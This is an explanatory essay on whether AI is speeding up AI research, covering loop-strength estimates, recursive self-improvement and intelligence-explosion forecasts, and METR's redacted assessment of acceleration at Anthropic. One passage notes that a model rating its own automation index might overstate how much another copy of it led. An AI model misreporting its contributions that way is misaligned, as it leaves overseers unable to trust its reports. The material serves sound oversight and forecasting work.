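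Algorithms matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a better training algorithm can help produce a better AI, while fixing a bug in a web browser generally can't. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running series on algorithmic progress. In one, the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on fixed hardware. AI is credited with five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained an average of about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration, and a language model is credited in only one of its updates.

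Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, since AI systems have set new records on several individual optimisation problems. Finding algorithms may be harder for AI than finding bugs, or people may have spent much less on it. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic has limited how much the public version of one of its models helps with developing frontier AI, so outsiders' progress may understate what the same model can do inside the company.

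Secrecy makes the lack of acceleration in public records weaker evidence against a speed-up inside companies. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has greatly sped up algorithm research inside companies, and a 30% chance that such a speed-up would show in public records. Seeing no acceleration in those records should then lower the observer's 20% estimate only to about 15%.

### The attribution problem

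Even a clear acceleration in public records wouldn't show how much of it came from AI and how much from other inputs, which have grown rapidly. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- or threefold a year and the number of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. With inputs growing this fast, progress would probably be rapid even if AI contributed nothing to research.

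Software progress is especially hard to separate from other sources of AI progress. Researchers usually estimate how much of a rise in capability came from extra computing power, then attribute the rest to software. Any error in measuring capability or computing power therefore distorts the estimate of software progress. One recent study estimates a 1.5-fold improvement a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, while other estimates range from threefold to tenfold.

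Estimates within that range can put r on either side of the growth model's threshold of 1. If progress is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose effort triples every year. A 2.5-fold yearly improvement in software then gives r = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.8, a threefold improvement gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, and a tenfold improvement gives r = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1.

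Better software may also be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

In this example, an AI system's capability depends on the quality of its algorithms, A, and the computing power used for training, T. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 100 adds nothing, but raising both to 100 increases capability to 10,000. An observer who saw only this last change might credit the algorithms with much of the gain and expect them to keep improving capability after the supply of new computers ran out.

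Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4 while computing power keeps growing, but about 0.5 to 2 if it stays fixed. Hutter was more sceptical and thought an intelligence explosion implausible on fixed computers, even with better algorithms. Forethought responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that better algorithms also let the same computers run more experiments. AI researchers might also design better experiments or learn more from small ones. These are reasonable ways to work around limited computing power, but public records can't show how well they would work, because computing power has never stopped growing for long enough.

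Revenue makes attribution even harder. If a better model earns more, the company can buy more chips and use them to train an even better model, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a further feedback loop. The growth in computing power is then partly a result of AI progress, even if the AI does no research.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the research loop by multiplying three quantities: how much software progress extra research effort produces (the same quantity as r), how much extra research effort a more capable AI provides, and how much more capable better software makes the AI. If the product is above 1, the loop can sustain its own acceleration.

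They set r at about 1 and estimate that multiplying software quality by 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15%, because 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1.

One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold and gives a loop strength of 0.56.

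Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true increase were 1.5-fold, the gain would be only about 2.6% per point, and the loop would have to be about six times stronger to sustain itself. That is within the range of roughly 5 to 10 times that Naam claims.

Other reasonable changes point the opposite way. If software improves tenfold a year while research effort triples, r is 2.1 instead of 1, and the fourfold productivity figure gives a loop strength of about 1.2. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI only doubled productivity, but all of that gain came with the last four points, the gain over those four would be about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

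| Source | What the estimate describes | Estimate | Needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Gain in research productivity per index point | About 9%, probably too high | 15% |
| Naam | Strength of today's loop | 10–20% of what is needed | 5–10 times today's strength |
| Forethought | r with fixed computing power | About 0.5–2 | Above 1 |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, asks whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself today, when people still do much of the research, while Forethought asks what would happen once AI could do all the research. The loop could be far too weak now and still become self-sustaining after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 for r is also in the middle of Forethought's range, so the two don't clearly disagree about how quickly ideas get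 harder to find.

Forethought's case for an explosion depends on past progress in software. For example, the central estimate of r is 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Forethought then raises its overall estimate because these studies leave out some improvements, such as new abilities, and lowers it to allow for fixed computing power. Both adjustments are large and rely mainly on judgement, so the evidence makes an explosion plausible without showing that one is likely.

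*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doesn't estimate the loop's present strength. It treats a measured strength above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against, but warns that rough measurements can't settle a case near the threshold. It also notes that a loop could matter without being self-sustaining. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

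### Evidence that would change the estimates

Cunningham and colleagues say that a 15% rise in Anthropic's research productivity after switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would meet their condition, because Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on Epoch's index. Ideally, a company would randomly assign researchers to use the older or newer model and measure how much each group achieved. Companies could also publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. It would be easier to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

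Naam also wants better data, and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. He expects AI to improve itself with increasing independence, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. A breakthrough that replaced diminishing returns with accelerating ones would therefore count heavily against his view. A large increase in the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models can reliably finish without help would presumably do so too.

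Forethought considers it an important open question whether past advances in software depended on growing computing power. The advances it suggests studying include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If most such advances needed ever larger computers, r would be lower with fixed computing power, and an explosion would be less likely. Researchers can study this partly from public information, by comparing old and new algorithms at several sizes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead calls for information that companies would have to supply, especially how long each round of training takes.

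Forethought also suggests that companies measure software progress continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders. A company might, for instance, agree not to exceed five times the recent pace without extra precautions. A large one-off speed-up would breach this limit quickly, whether or not it was self-sustaining, but an acceleration that was only just self-sustaining would take much longer to do so. At r = 1.2, starting from a four-month doubling, progress would take just over two years to become five times as fast, and by then the software would be about 16,000 times better.

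## What investigators find inside AI companies

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and it interviewed about 15 employees.

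Anthropic gave METR a great deal of information that outsiders never see. METR's list, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of which employees contributed to which advances. But the interviews left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

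In this project, METR studied how the company makes its models, a history that behavioural tests leave out. METR did not inspect any model's code or internal states.

### Two years of benchmark progress in one

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's capability index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other analyses of the data gave different results.

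| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but possibly near 1.3 or 3 |

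Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would make 1.9 a fairer figure for Anthropic.

The most useful data that inside access added to the trend came from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the 1.7 figure came from the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

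The newer models matter because a single jump can look like faster growth. Suppose an index usually rises by 10 points a year but gains an extra 9 points when one unusually good model comes out. It grows by 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual rate, and then returns to 10 points a year, so the underlying pace hasn't changed. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. The newer models kept scoring above the old trend, which makes that explanation much less plausible, although three models completed within about four months are a short record.

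The index also mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI agents are most useful on these tasks, because they can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score. Research at Anthropic may have sped up more for such tasks than for others. In the shadow evaluations described earlier, agents handled all the engineering but wrote papers that experts rejected. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks as one reason the index may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated how fast the models' real-world effects were growing.

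### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it calls a guess. It reasons partly by elimination. In a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR says it would be surprising for the company's overall progress to speed up a lot, because ideas get harder to find and much of the progress depends on growing computing power. A large speed-up would therefore require a remarkable increase in some other input.

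The obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration was faster growth in training compute, but METR is confident that this was not the cause. Training compute may well have kept growing at the same rate as before, which would explain why progress continued but not why it accelerated.

If this is right, the rest of the research must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from growing computing power and the other half from better algorithms, data and training methods. If the first half continued at the same pace, the second half would have to triple for the total to double:

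0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

AI that writes code and runs experiments is a good candidate for the cause, but the company might also have hired well or had several good ideas in the same year. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then.

The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they give limited support for that figure, because vague reports of a dramatic improvement would also fit a pace 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

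The 80% applies only to the extra speed. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI. If the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, AI has added 24% to the earlier pace, and if it is threefold, AI has added 160%. AI's contribution therefore varies almost sevenfold across METR's range, even if the 80% is exactly right.

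METR had no version of Anthropic working without AI to use as a comparison. In an experiment, a fixed-improver control would provide one. METR instead had to consider other explanations one at a time, and the effect of any cause that nobody thought of would be attributed to AI. Its evidence is still much better than public records, because METR could look at the company's figures for how much computing power it puts into its models, which outsiders can only estimate.

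Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said he understood METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

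The company's staff and models therefore make the improvements together. If METR's attribution is roughly right, each new model helps them build the next one faster, which would be recursive self-improvement by the company. That would not show that any of the models could do the same without the staff.

It also wouldn't establish self-sustaining acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. The extrapolation depends heavily on compounding, which METR's main estimate can't establish. The estimate compares the average pace in two periods, and a company that sped up once and then stayed at the new pace could produce the same ratio. METR saw hints that some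 growth rates had risen further recently. It found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the project.

### What employees say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

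METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company. If AI made just over half of the company's work 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the rest, which might include waiting for experiments to run, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. An engineer's report of "12 times" could therefore be accurate and still be consistent with METR's estimate.

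But the answers may not be accurate. In a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, contrasts this result with the rapid gains on benchmarks over the same period and examines what each kind of measurement rewards.

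The slowdown is out of date. In newer data from METR (2026), developers who returned for a second study appeared to be 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates were very uncertain. They were probably also too low, because people who benefit a lot from AI are reluctant to join a study that requires them to do some of their work without it.

The first trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers in it were wrong about whether AI was helping at all, even though they had just finished the tasks. The second study suggests that such trials get harder to run as the tools get better. A company could partly avoid this problem by randomly giving its researchers the old model or the new one, as Cunningham and colleagues proposed, because nobody would have to work without AI.

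Surveys outside Anthropic give lower figures. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier findings that people overestimate the effect. The answers were broadly consistent with one another, but that doesn't make them accurate. The developers in the trial also gave almost the same estimate before and after.

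Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR's assessment found what looks like a case of this.

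Records of output don't rely on people's judgments of their own productivity, but they can also mislead. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that standard economic models nevertheless imply that coding agents had more than doubled what each of Anthropic's researchers could achieve, though others at METR disagree.

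A simple formula, which is not Kwa's own model, illustrates how such an argument can work. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code when all other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Like Kwa, this calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is equivalent to a fourfold one, and output rises by only about 60%.

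### The companies' own measures

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

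The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%, or from agents doing extra work that people would never have done. The first possibility fits what the staff told METR. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings, and a model might overestimate how much of a project another copy of it had led.

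OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This is a claim about research skill, and such a system might speed up a company's research considerably or hardly at all, depending on how long people spend defining the tasks and checking the results. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

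A company also decides how to describe its measurements. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR could also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

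KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The problem was in what Anthropic had written about its models, so finding it required access to both versions of the report, and no test of the models could have revealed it.

### A threshold at a factor of two

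The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has a rule about it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which risks should trigger stronger precautions. As Cotra summarises the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
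2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic stated in the documents for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

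METR's measurements can't settle this, because its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to both sides of 2. The baselines also differ. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared the current pace with March 2024 to October 2025. METR gives reasons to think Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an estimate of 1.9 becomes about 1.6. But if AI was already speeding up the research by late 2025, METR's baseline includes some of the effect it was meant to exclude, and the true ratio is higher.

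The policy's second condition is much easier to meet because it only requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR's 80% figure could satisfy it even if the figure is badly wrong.

### Evidence that readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions freely and to disclose that there were redactions and whether important findings depended on them. But METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

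McCandlish defended the redactions in his reply. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other companies how to go faster. That would increase the risks METR is worried about.

This is a good argument for keeping research methods secret, but it is less convincing for estimates of the overall pace, which give competitors little to copy. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Some of those redactions may be justified, because a detailed breakdown might show competitors where to look, but readers can't tell which ones are. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them, and supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

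The cost of secrecy can be put in terms of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, and that investigators would report a doubling in 80% of cases where it was real and 20% of cases where it wasn't. The report then raises the probability to 63%. If other experts could check the evidence and reduce the rate of false reports to 5%, the same conclusion would raise it to 87%. (All these rates are invented.)

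There are several reasons to trust METR's judgement. It depends on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It disclosed that its team disagreed about the findings, with most but not all of the people who worked on the project believing that Anthropic's pace has doubled. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

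METR's independence still has limits. Companies give METR free use of their models, and it can do this kind of work only if they give it access. At Anthropic, the two employees who worked most closely with the team collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. They were probably the best people to ask, but METR therefore depended on Anthropic for much of what it knew about the company. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes closer access that Anthropic granted METR in October, which raised similar questions about independent oversight and transparency. More access would make it harder for a company to leave out inconvenient data, but it could also make the evaluator more reluctant to risk losing that access.

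Anthropic's interests are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might welcome rapid progress, but a finding that it had crossed its own safety threshold could bring costly precautions. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but his agreement isn't independent confirmation, because he is the officer responsible for the scaling policy and his company supplied the data. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stands against the policy.

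For some purposes, outsiders don't need to know what is happening inside an AI company. If models are improving twice as fast, people have half as long to prepare for each new ability, whether the cause is AI, new staff or a lucky discovery. Outsiders can measure that pace by testing released models, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests. But these measurements may come late, because a company may use a model for months before anyone outside can test it.

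The cause of a speed-up matters more when predicting what comes next. A speed-up from a burst of hiring would probably fade when the hiring stopped, but one from AI could grow with each better model. Only someone with access to the company's records has much chance of telling the two apart early on. But outsiders can check part of the answer later. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, independent testers can find out whether they score as far above the old trend as the company's figures indicate.
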